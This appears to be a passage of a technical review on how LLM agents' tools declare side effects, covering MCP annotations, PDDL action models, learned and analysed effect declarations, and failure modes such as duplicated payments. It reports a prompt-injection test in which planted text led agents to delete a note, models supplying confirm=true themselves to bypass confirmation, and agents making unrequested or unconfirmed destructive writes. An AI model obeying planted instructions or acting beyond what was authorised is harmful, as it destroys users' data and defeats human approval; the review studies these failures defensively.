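τ²-bench scores a run by its final database, so an extra change to a reservation can make the run fail even if no rule forbids that change. By this measure, 145 of the 250 airline runs with gates still failed. Reddy and colleagues don't report how many of these failures involved an unwanted change and how many involved a missing one.

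*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* gives a breakdown for an agent without a gate. The agent, based on the model Qwen3-235B, acted wrongly in 54 of 100 airline runs:

| What went wrong | Runs |
|---|---|
| Extra writes only | 35 |
| Right tools, wrong arguments | 9 |
| Both | 10 |

Extra writes therefore occurred in 45 of the 54 wrong runs. A precondition check can stop an extra write that breaks a rule, but not one that the policy allows and the customer didn't ask for. Catching that kind of write requires comparing what the call changes with what the customer requested.

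The benchmark can make this comparison afterward because it includes the correct result for every task. A company has no such result for Ada's request. Declared effects would give the company a prediction to compare with the request before the call runs.

Precondition checks can still prevent a side effect that somebody has foreseen. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times, which suggests such a condition can be very reliable when the database contains the facts it depends on. The company could put a similar gate on `delete_customer` and every other tool that can remove an invoice.

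These experiments provide almost no evidence about side effects that nobody has foreseen. A better test would use tasks that list every change the user has authorized, like the office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. Researchers could give one group of agents only precondition checks and another group a checker that also checks the tools' effects, then count the unauthorized changes each group makes. The tools would have to declare what they change, or at least what type of effect they have.

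## What do tools declare about their effects today, and what does it change?

MCP already lets tools declare something about their effects. Since March 2025, a server (the program that offers the tools) has been able to attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool:

| Annotation | What it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | no |
| `destructiveHint` | If the tool makes changes, can they be destructive, not just additions? | yes |
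| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | no |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool interact with outside parties? | yes |

For `delete_customer`, a careful author would write:

```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": true,
  "idempotentHint": true,
  "openWorldHint": false
}
```

The tool counts as idempotent because deleting Ada twice leaves the same state as deleting her once. `archive_invoice` would have the same values, except that `destructiveHint` would be false, since it only adds a copy.

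By default, an application should assume that a tool without annotations can destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the Model Context Protocol project's blog, explains that the first three annotations mostly help an application decide whether to ask the user before a call. `openWorldHint` also matters after the call, because an attacker may have planted instructions in text from outside.

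MCP defines all four annotations as hints, and applications must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. When the project first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what an application could do with an untrusted flag. Basil Hosmer argued that applications should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The project compromised by leaving the weight given to annotations up to each application.

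Hosmer's position makes sense for an application that follows the defaults. Such an application already treats every tool as dangerous, so a warning has no effect. Only reassuring values, such as "read-only" or "not destructive", change what the application does, and it can't rely on those unless the server is trusted.

### A hint or a contract

Hungerford and colleagues distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. A good hint is useful even if some servers get it wrong. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, they would put the guarantee somewhere that can enforce it, such as the authorization system or the program that runs the tool.

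By this standard, the effects a checker needs are a contract, because if they omit even one deletion, the checker can let Ada's one-call plan through. `readOnlyHint` is also close to a contract, because its main use is to let an application skip a confirmation dialog, which is safe only if the hint is true.

The post also suggests asking what an application would do differently because of a proposed annotation, and whether the annotation helps with combinations of tools. Declared effects would do well on both questions, since a checker could use them to reject a plan and to simulate several calls in sequence. Combinations matter because a tool that searches email may be harmless by itself but dangerous if the agent also reads untrusted web pages and can send data out.

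Proposals to extend the vocabulary have made little visible progress. In March 2026 there were five, including annotations for trust and sensitivity and a hint for tools that handle secrets. An interest group then formed to consider them together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists four drafts: checks before a call, trust and sensitivity, a more comprehensive set of annotations, and model preferences. The group can recommend changes but not adopt them. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a detailed account of the July release, includes no change to the annotations. In November, the project set March 30, 2027 as the target for the next release and said proposals that weren't ready would move to a later one.

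The group is also considering annotations that can change from one call to the next. These would suit `delete_customer`, which is harmless for a customer with no invoices. A fixed hint gives the same warning for that customer as for Ada.

A company that runs both the server and the application could declare effects without waiting for a standard. It could store a full PDDL action in `_meta`, the metadata field that MCP tools have for private extensions, under a name such as `com.example/effects`. Its own checker could read the action, although other applications would ignore it. Hungerford and colleagues recommend using this field to test an idea before proposing it as a standard.

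### What servers declare

On July 27, 2026, Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, took a snapshot of the official MCP registry and asked 9,234 remote servers for their tool lists. About half returned at least one tool, giving 98,291 in total. A single publisher accounted for 45.0% of these and set all four annotations on every one, which raises the overall figures considerably:

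| Share of tools with | All tools | Without that publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| A destructive hint that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| A hint that the tool is destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The third row is low because `destructiveHint` has no meaning for a read-only tool. Servers set it on 65.8% of all tools, but most of those are also marked read-only. Only about 3,000 tools in the census are explicitly marked as destructive.

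Some server developers clearly choose annotations tool by tool. Of the servers that offered several tools and sent any annotations, 76.7% used more than one combination of values. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so they can't tell how many annotations were correct.

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly selected 400 servers that users install on their own computers and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying passwords. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. In a small set of well-known servers chosen by hand, the figure was 41.5%, so studies of popular servers probably overstate how many tools have annotations.

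In the random draw, 72 servers had annotations on all their tools and 122 had none. None of the 2,766 tools had a serious error in its input schema. Tool authors therefore describe how to call a tool much more reliably than they describe what it does. One likely reason is that a broken schema stops the tool from working, while a missing annotation has no immediate consequence for the author.

### What applications do with the hints

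An annotation can prevent harm only if an application acts on it. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of servers and applications to check whether a person must approve a destructive call under default settings. They count a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

The application can show a person a confirmation dialog before it forwards the call, or the server can send a confirmation request for the application to pass on. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server, and most of those don't have a destructive annotation either.

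Even the servers that ask for confirmation often don't require the user to give it. The researchers found 168 tools that ask the user by default before a destructive action. If the application can't relay the question to the user, 30 of these tools go ahead anyway, 100 accept a confirmation flag that the model can set itself, and 38 block the action. One server for mapping software skips its own confirmation step because its author expects applications to handle confirmation.

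Of 25 popular open-source applications, 16 have no approval step by default, seven ask before ordinary calls, and one, Qwen Code, lets a language model decide whether to ask. Only Codex CLI decides from the annotations that describe a tool's effects. It skips the approval dialog if a tool is marked read-only and not destructive, or if it is marked non-destructive and closed to the outside world. Marking a tool as destructive changed nothing in 23 of the 25 applications, because they either asked anyway or ignored the hint.

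In a live test, Yao and colleagues built a server with a `delete_note` tool and planted an instruction in the list of notes telling the agent to also delete a note about tax records. They ran five low-cost models through four software kits for building agents, none of which asks for approval by default. When the only protection was an annotation marking the tool as destructive, all 180 attempted deletions went through. In another version, the tool required the argument `confirm=true`. Even when the planted text didn't mention this argument, the models usually supplied it, and 127 of 169 attempts succeeded.

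The researchers then paired the destructive tools in their sample with each of the 25 applications and calculated what different defaults would achieve:

| Default in every application | Destructive pairs with no required approval | Harmless pairs where the user is asked |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Pass on every question from a server | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Ask unless the tool is marked read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 82.6% |

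The last column covers only tools that a simple program flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be. These figures count pairs, not real calls. Users can also change the defaults. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, reduces the 60.7% to 47.5%.

Following MCP's own defaults would therefore close most of the gap, but it would also mean asking users many more questions. The number would be high largely because so many harmless tools have no annotations, so server authors could reduce it by annotating them. Until they do, users may approve the dialogs without reading them. Yao and colleagues measured only whether a dialog exists, so their results would not show this.

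The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that their servers mark as safe. Some authors may have done this in good faith. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so an author could reasonably mark it as non-destructive, but Yao and colleagues count it as destructive because nobody can unsend it. Codex CLI would still ask for approval before running such a tool if its author had also marked it as reaching the outside world.

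In Ada's case, a dialog would make someone look at the deletion before it happened. But `delete_customer(ada)` is destructive whether or not the assistant has archived the invoices, so the dialog would look the same in the harmful plan and the safe one, and the person would have to know to check the archive.

### Effect types and footprints

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested a richer declaration. Their simulated environment, EffectWorld, gives every tool one of four effect types, each with a rule for using it:

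| Effect type | What the tool does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments | Don't call it for a value you already know |
| Read | Looks at the state | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that can be corrected later | Read the state first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

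Sending an email counts as destructive here because the recipients have read it. Each tool also declares whether it is idempotent and what it reads and writes. This footprint is written as patterns over the tool's arguments. For example, `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, while `find_events` reads `event:*`, meaning any event.

These declarations are enough to define a safe trace, where a trace is the record of an agent's calls and messages. Kovalenko and Redchych call a trace effect-safe if it meets three conditions:

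- Every destructive call follows a proposal that the user confirmed.
- The agent repeats no write that isn't idempotent.
- The agent reads the relevant state before every write.

A program can test all three without a human or a second model to judge the trace. A program could also use the declared footprints to find unnecessary calls and shorten wasteful traces to the minimum number of calls. On one set of tasks, this reduced the average from 4.52 calls to 2.11.

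In this notation, `delete_customer` might look like this:

```
delete_customer(customer_id)
    effect       destructive
    idempotent   yes
    reads        customer:{customer_id}
    writes       customer:{customer_id}, invoice:*
```

The pattern for invoices is broad because the call's only argument is the customer's ID. The author can't write "invoices issued to this customer" unless the invoices' names include that ID. A checker would again have to assume that Ben's invoices could be lost.

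Suppose the assistant reads Ada's record and her invoices, proposes the deletion, gets a manager's approval and makes the call once. This trace is effect-safe, but the call still deletes two invoices. The third condition helps a little, because it requires the assistant to read the invoices before deleting them. If the author had left the invoices out of the footprint, the assistant could have deleted them without reading them.

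EffectWorld also fails a task if the agent changes anything outside the goal, so it would catch the lost invoices. It checks this by running the calls in the simulated environment and inspecting the final state. The declarations alone don't contain enough information to calculate that state.

Kovalenko and Redchych used the environment to train small language models. Before training, the main one, Qwen3-4B, made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks. After training on such tasks, it made none. They then tested it on 547 shopping tasks with tools it had never seen. With the main version of the training, success rose from 74% to 83%, but unconfirmed destructive calls also rose, from 7 to 24. When the task was to buy something, the trained models paid without asking in roughly half the cases or more.

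This training did not include the declarations, and the models seem to have learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools. In another version, the researchers added the effect type to each tool's description and renamed the tools in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed calls on the shopping tasks fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance.

These models all had at most four billion parameters, and larger ones may generalize better. Still, the result supports having ordinary code enforce the confirmation rule. A program only has to look up the effect type, so it can apply the same rule to a shopping tool as to an office tool.

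### When the agent can't tell what happened

An agent also needs to know about effects after a call, particularly if the connection drops. If the assistant refunds one of Ada's payments and receives no reply, trying again might pay her twice, but not trying again might leave her unpaid. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, describes this situation formally. Let h and h′ be two possible histories:

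```
observation(h) = observation(h′)
safe-actions(h) ∩ safe-actions(h′) = ∅
```

The agent sees the same thing whether or not the refund went through, and no next action is safe in both cases, so even a very capable model can only guess. An interface can solve this problem by letting the agent find out what happened, for example by looking up the refund's status. It can also make one action safe in both cases. If the agent attaches a unique key to the refund and the service ignores a second request with the same key, the agent can always safely try again.

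Wang calls the information needed here "effect semantics". It includes a call's preconditions, the scope of its effects, whether it is safe to repeat, when its effect becomes final, who may authorize it, and how to compensate for it. To measure how much this information matters, Wang tested Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol through different interfaces, keeping the tasks, data and failures the same.

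In tasks where the action took effect but the reply was lost, interfaces with effect semantics reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points. In tasks where the record changed or the agent lost its permission between planning and acting, the correct response was often to do nothing. Stronger effect semantics reduced unsafe commits (actions that went through when they shouldn't have) in these tasks by 50.0 points. In a smaller test on a real SQLite database, the weaker interfaces led to nine duplicate actions and three unsafe commits, while the stronger ones led to none.

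These numbers are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in practice, because Wang caused the failures deliberately. They also don't isolate the benefit of describing effects, because the stronger interfaces enforced some of what they declared, for instance by detecting a repeated request or rejecting a write based on outdated information. Much of the improvement may come from this enforcement, since an agent that only read that a refund was unsafe to repeat would still not know whether the first refund had gone through.

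### How this compares with a PDDL action

None of these declarations contains everything in the PDDL action for `delete_customer`, although some include information that the action lacks:

| Does it declare... | MCP hints | EffectWorld | Wang's effect semantics | PDDL action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what must hold before the call? | no | no | yes | yes |
| which records the call may change? | no | yes, by pattern | yes, as a scope | yes |
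| which facts become true or false? | no | no | no | yes |
| whether repeating the call is safe? | yes | yes | yes | only if the author models it |
| how to compensate for the effect? | no | no | yes | no |

The third row matters most for checking a plan in advance. The PDDL action lets a checker distinguish Ada's one-call plan from the safer three-step plan, whereas the other declarations only let it flag the deletion for attention.

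Simple action models handle repeated actions poorly. If an action has fixed add and delete lists, running it a second time changes nothing further in the model. Suppose a refund tool only adds the fact `refunded(inv1)`. The model then predicts the same state after two refunds as after one, even though the customer receives the money twice. Whoever writes the model could track the total amount refunded, which PDDL also allows, but explicitly stating that the tool isn't idempotent is simpler and harder to overlook.

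A checker can also treat the MCP hints from a trusted server as a very rough action model:

```
readOnlyHint: true        every fact stays as it was
destructiveHint: false    true facts stay true, false facts become unknown
otherwise                 every fact becomes unknown
```

The company's archiving rule requires certain facts to stay true, so a call marked read-only or non-destructive can't break it. The checker can let such calls through without any other information about them. For a rule that requires facts to stay false, such as "no invoice is public", only the read-only hint rules out a violation.

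With the rough model, the checker can clear `archive_invoice` as harmless but can't confirm that it creates an archive copy. It also can't confirm that `delete_customer` removes Ada or that it leaves the other customers in place. To approve the three-step plan, the checker needs full declarations for both tools. A company with hundreds of tools could start by writing full declarations for its destructive tools and the tools that make those safe to use, and rely on hints for the rest.

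## Who writes the declarations, and what happens when they are wrong?

The vendor's developers could write a full declaration for `delete_customer`, or a language model could draft it from the documentation. A learning program could infer it from records of past deletions, and an analysis program could derive it from the tool's code.

A tool's developers know it best, but they tend to describe its purpose and leave out whatever seems incidental. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a tool whose description mentions only that it writes text to a file. Its code also sends the length of the text to a service that collects usage statistics, which may leak private information if the user is working on confidential software. Some MCP servers already mark destructive tools as safe, and there are many more ways to get a full declaration wrong.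 Someone also has to revise the declaration whenever the tool changes.

### Drafts by a language model

Babu and Iyer built Contract2Tool because writing declarations by hand for hundreds or thousands of tools is expensive and error-prone. They tested it on 100 artificial tools, mostly for calendars, email and files. Each tool had a reference contract listing what the tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. Language models had to reconstruct these contracts from various kinds of evidence, including traces, which record the state before and after each call.

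The scores for preconditions and effects are F1 scores, which fall if a model leaves out correct items or adds wrong ones. A perfect score is 1. The first three rows are averages over several models:

| Evidence | Preconditions | Effects | Contracts that match exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name, description and schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| The same, plus documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
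| Documentation and traces (Claude Opus 4.8) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |

Documentation helped with preconditions but not with effects. For example, a calendar search is documented as returning a list of events, but the next tool needs the identifier of one event. The traces showed that the search supplies this identifier.

Babu and Iyer then used the contracts to show an agent only the tool it needed next. Over 102 tasks, agents succeeded 98.0% of the time with the contracts that Opus 4.8 wrote and 99.0% with the reference contracts. Agents that could see all 100 tools succeeded 77.5% of the time.

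The drafts were therefore almost as good as the reference contracts for choosing the next tool. This doesn't show that they are good enough for checking side effects, because an "effect" here is something a tool produces for later steps, and the contracts have no delete list. A contract for `delete_customer` could match its reference exactly without mentioning invoices. The tool calls were also simulated, and the traces came mostly from correct solutions to the benchmark's tasks, so they contained the facts those tasks needed. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts of high-risk tools, including those that delete things.

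### Models that write PDDL

PDDL does describe deletions, and language models have become good at writing some parts of it. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste had models build planning problems one tool call at a time, with separate tools for adding objects, facts about the initial state, and goals. The Unified Planning library stores the problem as it grows and rejects any addition that doesn't fit, such as a fact about an undeclared object. An ordinary planner then looks for a plan.

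The test covered 2,550 problems from three standard domains: stacking blocks (Blocksworld), delivering packages (Logistics) and operating planetary rovers (Rovers). Two open-weight models, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-OSS, each described 98 to 100% of the problems in each domain without error. Overall, Qwen 3.5 made mistakes in 6 problems (0.2%) and GPT-OSS in 15 (0.6%). When the same models wrote the whole problem as one PDDL text, they got 7.1% and 5.5% of the problems wrong.

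These results are weak evidence that language models can write declarations for real tools, mainly because the researchers supplied the action models and the language models wrote only the objects, the initial state and the goal. For Ada, this would mean translating the request and the contents of the database into fluents, with the `delete_customer` action already written. The prompts also followed templates that stated every fact the model needed, whereas a manager who asks for Ada's deletion won't list her invoices.

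The domains are also textbook examples, with no undocumented effects to find. Their rules have been public for decades, so the models have probably seen them in training. Saraiva and Kirste call them toy problems, far from real-world ones.

In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) had models write the actions too. Each model received an English description of the domain and problem, with the names of the actions, and had to work out the fluents, preconditions and effects. It could check its syntax, run a planner, and have a second agent review the resulting plan. The researchers then ran the final plan in a simulator that followed the true rules.

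The best of six models, DeepSeek v4 Flash, solved 95 of 106 problems (89.6%), while the others solved between 0% and 61%. In nine of its eleven failures, DeepSeek's PDDL was well formed and the planner found a plan, but it failed in the simulator. In one domain, where a robot arm sorts rings on pegs, models often left out the rule that the arm can't take a ring from underneath another. Without the second agent's review, DeepSeek's success rate in that domain fell from 93% to 40%.

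The simulator catches a missing precondition by rejecting the action, but it catches a missing side effect only if that effect interferes with the goal. Suppose a model drafted `delete_customer` without the line about invoices. The planner would find the one-call plan, and running it would delete Ada's record, so the draft would get a full score. Laule and colleagues do not claim that the generated PDDL is equivalent to the original. Stronger models would probably score higher, but this test would still not measure whether they had found all the side effects.

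### Learning from recorded runs

A program that learns from traces can be much more careful. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, start from records of successful runs and work out the limits within which each action's true description must lie. In their notation, "the invoice is off file" is also a fact, so the effects include deletions:

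```
∅  ⊆  preconditions of a  ⊆  facts true before every recorded run of a

facts that became true      ⊆  effects of a  ⊆  facts true after every
in some recorded run of a                       recorded run of a
```

The program then chooses the most cautious description, with the longest possible list of preconditions and the shortest possible list of effects. In the paper's example, a truck drives from A to B while a package is waiting at B. After this one run, the learned model permits the drive only when the package is at B. The program drops that condition after a run in which the truck makes the same drive with the package somewhere else.

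The learned model can safely list few effects because it lists many preconditions, which protect against the kind of missing effect that let Ada's one-call plan through earlier. Suppose an action never changed a certain fact in the observed runs. If the fact was true in some runs and false in others, the action evidently doesn't affect it. If the fact had the same value in every run, the action might set it to that value, but the model permits the action only when the fact already has that value, so leaving out the possible effect makes no difference.

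Suppose staff repeatedly delete and restore one customer in the company's test database, always removing that customer's only invoice first. The learned model then permits the deletion only when the invoice is already gone. After one run in which the customer is deleted with the invoice still in the database, the program drops this precondition. The invoice disappears in the same run, so the program also adds its removal as an effect of deleting the customer.

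Stern and Juba proved that any plan that works in the learned model also works in reality, no matter how few runs the program has seen. With too few runs, however, it will often find no plan at all. They also calculated how many runs are enough to make this rare:

```
m  ≥  (2 ln d) · A / ε · (X + log₂(2A / δ))
```

The number of recorded runs the program needs to learn from depends on the number of actions, the number of variables and the largest number of values a variable can have. For 20 actions and 50 true-or-false facts, about 16,500 runs are enough to give at least 95% confidence that the program will fail on no more than 10% of tasks similar to those in the records. A customer database has far more than 50 facts if every invoice counts separately, so a company would need a version of the program that learns general rules about customers and invoices.

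*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) combines the cautious model with an optimistic one that allows a plan whenever the true model does. If the optimistic model allows no plan for deleting Ada, the assistant can report that none exists. If the optimistic model allows a plan but the cautious one doesn't, someone could test the doubtful action on a copy of the database.

### Effects that nobody recorded

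Stern and Juba's guarantee assumes that the traces show the complete state. Suppose the company's log covers the customer table but not the invoice table. Deleting a customer with three invoices then leaves the same kind of trace as deleting a customer with none. However many deletions the log contains, the program can't list the loss of invoices as an effect or require as a precondition that the customer has none, because the log doesn't record invoices. The learned model would be correct about every fact in the log and would still let Ada's one-call plan through.

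In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise warn that people who set goals for a learned model may not know which facts it contains, whereas people who build a model by hand have to think about the part of the world it describes. However, a model learned from detailed data may include facts that nobody would have thought to mention, so a planner can at least detect when they change. Klassen and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn more of an action's effects than a particular goal requires.

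For the company, this means recording as much as it can. If it copied the whole database, deleted a customer with several invoices from the copy and compared every table before and after, it would find the missing effect on the first try. It could still miss rare behavior, such as a procedure that runs only for customers with a subscription.

### Reading the code

Code analysis can find effects that do not appear in any recorded run, because it covers every way the program could run. Adam and colleagues at Brown University built a prototype for tools written in Rust. It starts where a tool call enters the code and follows the data to library functions that affect the outside world, such as those that write files or send data over a network.

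The result is a short list called a synopsis. The synopsis for the file-writing tool has three lines: the path can affect a file write, the text can affect a file write, and the text can affect a network write. The third line reveals the usage statistics that the description left out.

The analysis can't determine which file the tool will write to, because the path arrives with the call. A checker relying only on the synopsis would have to assume that the tool might overwrite any file. Adam and colleagues therefore have developers wrap each such operation in a sandbox, a small piece of code that compares the actual path or address with a policy sent along with the call. The analysis then confirms that the developer has wrapped every operation and that nothing in the code can alter the policy before it reaches the sandbox.

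They tried this in three situations, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one, an agent copies a settings file into a project and then publishes the project. In the harmful version, the file contains a secret key.

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
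| Code analysis with a sandbox for each operation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six cases on one server are only a demonstration, and Adam and colleagues assumed that a suitable policy was available for each. They expect more false alarms on the many tool servers written in Python or JavaScript, which are harder to analyze reliably. The user also needs technical proof that the server is running the code that the program analyzed.

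A synopsis is a footprint rather than a full declaration because it covers types of operation, such as writing a file, but not facts such as whether an invoice is archived. For `delete_customer`, the analysis would show that the tool sends a command to a database, but not what the database then does.

### Declaring a doubt

An author who isn't sure about a precondition or effect can say so in the declaration. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do) and the later *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) both deal with planning with models known to be incomplete. In the earlier paper, whoever writes the model can list possible preconditions and effects, each with a probability, alongside the certain ones. For example, a robot's gripper may have a fault that stops it from lifting heavy balls, so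 "the ball is light" is a possible precondition of picking one up.

Each possible item is either real or not, so K of them give 2ᴷ candidate models. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the candidate models in which it reaches the goal. Suppose the goal includes following the company's archiving rule, and whoever wrote `delete_customer` thinks there is a 50% chance that it deletes the customer's invoices. The one-call plan has a robustness of 0.5, while the three-step plan has a robustness of 1 because the archive copies survive either way.

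Calculating robustness exactly is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, because a program may have to count how many candidates succeed, and the number of candidates doubles with each doubt. Ten doubts give 1,024 candidates.

Robustness can also mislead when the same tool runs many times. If the author puts the chance that the tool deletes invoices at 5%, the one-call plan scores 0.95. But the 5% describes the author's uncertainty about how the tool works, so if the tool does delete invoices, it does so for every customer who has any, not for one in twenty. For an irreversible loss, it is safer to require that the plan work in every candidate model. The footprint check described earlier does this without probabilities, by treating each doubtful fact as unknown.

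Nguyen and colleagues assume that an action affects nothing outside the author's lists of certain and possible effects. Their method therefore handles effects the author is unsure about, but not effects the author overlooked.

### Broad and narrow mistakes

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tests how different mistakes in declarations affect a working system. The Atomix system groups an agent's calls and holds back irreversible ones, such as sending an email, until the group is complete and no earlier work on the same resources is outstanding. If something fails, it discards the held calls and tries to undo the others with compensating actions, such as cancelling a hotel booking.

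To do this, it needs a declaration of each tool's scope (the resources it reads or changes), its effect class (for example, reversible or irreversible) and its compensation, if it has one. The researchers introduced one type of error at a time and ran 200 trials with each:

| Error in the declaration | Broken consistency rules | Irreversible effects let through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Scope too broad | 0 | 0 |
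| Scope too narrow | 66 | 0 |
| Wrong effect class | 0 | 17 |
| Missing compensation | 0 | 35 |

Only the scopes that were too broad failed closed. The other errors failed open, although Atomix raised an alert when a compensation was missing.

The researchers made these errors on purpose, so the figures don't measure how often people make them when writing real declarations. The figures also depend on the test. In another experiment, where the declaration put email in the wrong class, 300 of 500 emails that should have been stopped went out, compared with none when the class was right. The direction of each error's effect is more likely than the figures to carry over to other systems. A scope that is too broad makes Atomix wait for work unrelated to the call, while one that is too narrow can let it go ahead when it should wait.

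A scope can also be too narrow because one resource can have several names. The researchers collected 28 cases in which two operations should have conflicted, and comparing resource names as plain text missed 12 of them for this reason. For example, if one tool's declaration used `customer:ada` and another's used Ada's account number, a checker would treat them as two customers.

Declarations that are too broad cause false conflicts and unnecessary waiting. When Mohammadi and colleagues treated everything as a single resource, Atomix caught all 28 real conflicts but also reported 28 false ones. When 64 agents worked on unrelated orders, a single shared lock made them wait an average of 2.4 seconds per task. With a separate scope for each order, they didn't wait.

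In a plan checker, a footprint that is too broad causes needless refusals rather than delays. Unlike a delay, which ends by itself, a refusal needs a person to resolve it. If the footprint covers the whole live database, `delete_customer` becomes almost unusable, and people don't tolerate this for long. Adam and colleagues expect users to quickly disable blanket restrictions, such as a sandbox without network access.

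In a declaration, it is safer to include too much than too little in the preconditions and the footprint. For effects that protect something, such as the archive copy that `archive_invoice` creates, it is safer to include too little. Stern and Juba's cautious model likewise has long preconditions and short effects, and its preconditions serve as a footprint.

The company could begin with a broad footprint and narrow it as evidence comes in. A language model might draft the declaration of `delete_customer` from the documentation. Code analysis would show that the tool writes to the database, so the first footprint would be the whole database. Trial deletions on a full copy might then change only the customer's record and invoices. Before anyone narrowed the footprint to those, an administrator should check the database's foreign keys and triggers, because a few trials can't rule out an effect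 that occurs only for certain customers. The company would have to repeat the trials whenever the vendor updated the tool or somebody changed the database settings.

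## What can be checked when effects pass to other systems, other people or arbitrary code?

Trials on a copy of the database show what `delete_customer` does to the company's own tables, but not what the delivery company does after a webhook notifies it that Ada's account is gone. Classical planning avoids such cases by assuming that the agent is the only cause of change and that each action has a known result. The first assumption fails when an effect reaches people or systems that can react to it. The second fails when a reply is lost, or when the tool runs whatever code the agent writes.

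### Effects and observations

Suppose the company also lets the assistant pay suppliers' bills with a tool called `pay_invoice`. A checker that follows the transition rule keeps one record, the predicted state, and treats it as the actual state. Trofimov and Novikov keep two records. One lists the effects that occurred, and the other marks each attempt as "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown", based on what the program running the agent has observed. A payment marked "unknown" has either gone through or not, but the program hasn't observed which.

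Their model also includes how the whole task ends. The task commits if the program declares it done, and aborts if the program gives up on it. An effect survives if it occurred and no later action cancelled it. The run is safe if the surviving effects fit the way the task ended, which is a stricter test than whether each call succeeded. There are eight ways to fail it:

| Source | Anomaly | What goes wrong | What would prevent it |
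|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown outcome | Duplicated effect | One intended action takes effect twice | The tool recognizes a repeated request |
| Unknown outcome | Missing effect | The task commits without an effect it needed | The tool can report reliably what happened |
| Unknown outcome | Orphaned compensation | The agent cancels an action without knowing whether it took effect | The program learns the outcome before it compensates |
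| Workflow structure | Residue | An aborted task leaves an effect behind | The tool can hold the effect back or cancel it |
| Workflow structure | Premature effect | An effect that may not survive goes out before the task is settled | The tool offers a preview or a temporary hold |
| Workflow structure | Contaminated effect | A committed effect depends on one that doesn't survive | The program can track which effects depend on which |
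| Outside interaction | Conflicting effects | Two independent runs change the same thing, and the order matters | Something puts the changes in order |
| Outside interaction | Phantom compensation | Somebody outside has already reacted to an effect that the agent cancels | The agent controls who sees the effect, and when |

Trofimov and Novikov conjecture that every loss of control their model can represent falls into one of the three groups, but they haven't proved it. They leave out planning mistakes, such as booking a hotel in the wrong city, and tools with false declarations.

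### An invoice, a trip and an offer

The duplicated effect arises in the same way as the double refund in Wang's example, when a reply gets lost. Here the assistant pays a supplier's invoice:

```
attempt 1   pay_invoice(inv7)
            in the world:   the supplier receives the money
            observed:       unknown
attempt 2   pay_invoice(inv7)
            in the world:   the supplier receives the money again
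```

The assistant could also have assumed that the first payment worked, or asked for a refund to be safe. Each choice is wrong in one of the two possible situations:

| Next step | If the first payment went through | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pay again | The supplier gets the money twice | The supplier gets the money once |
| Mark the invoice as paid | The record is correct | The supplier gets nothing |
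| Ask for a refund | The payment is cancelled | The supplier refunds money it never received |

These three choices produce the first three anomalies. A refund tool could avoid the problem in the last row by looking up the original payment and refunding it only if it exists. The assistant could then call the tool without knowing whether the payment exists.

Databases have long had a similar problem, but the uncertainty is temporary because the participants run a recovery procedure that settles the outcome. An outside payment service runs no such procedure with the agent, so the outcome of a payment stays unknown until the service offers a way to check it.

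In the second example, an agent has 1,500 euros for a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel simultaneously. Both calls succeed, which puts the trip 100 euros over budget. The agent aborts the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the aborted task still costs 900 euros.

Preconditions on each booking wouldn't have prevented the overspending, because each price is within the budget on its own. A checker that simulated both calls could have added the prices, but only if it knew them. A tool's declaration doesn't include them, since the airline can change them at any time. If the hotel allowed free cancellation, the agent could have booked it first, looked up the flight's price, and then cancelled the hotel if the total was too high. So even when nobody can predict the exact size of an effect, it helps to know whether it can be cancelled.

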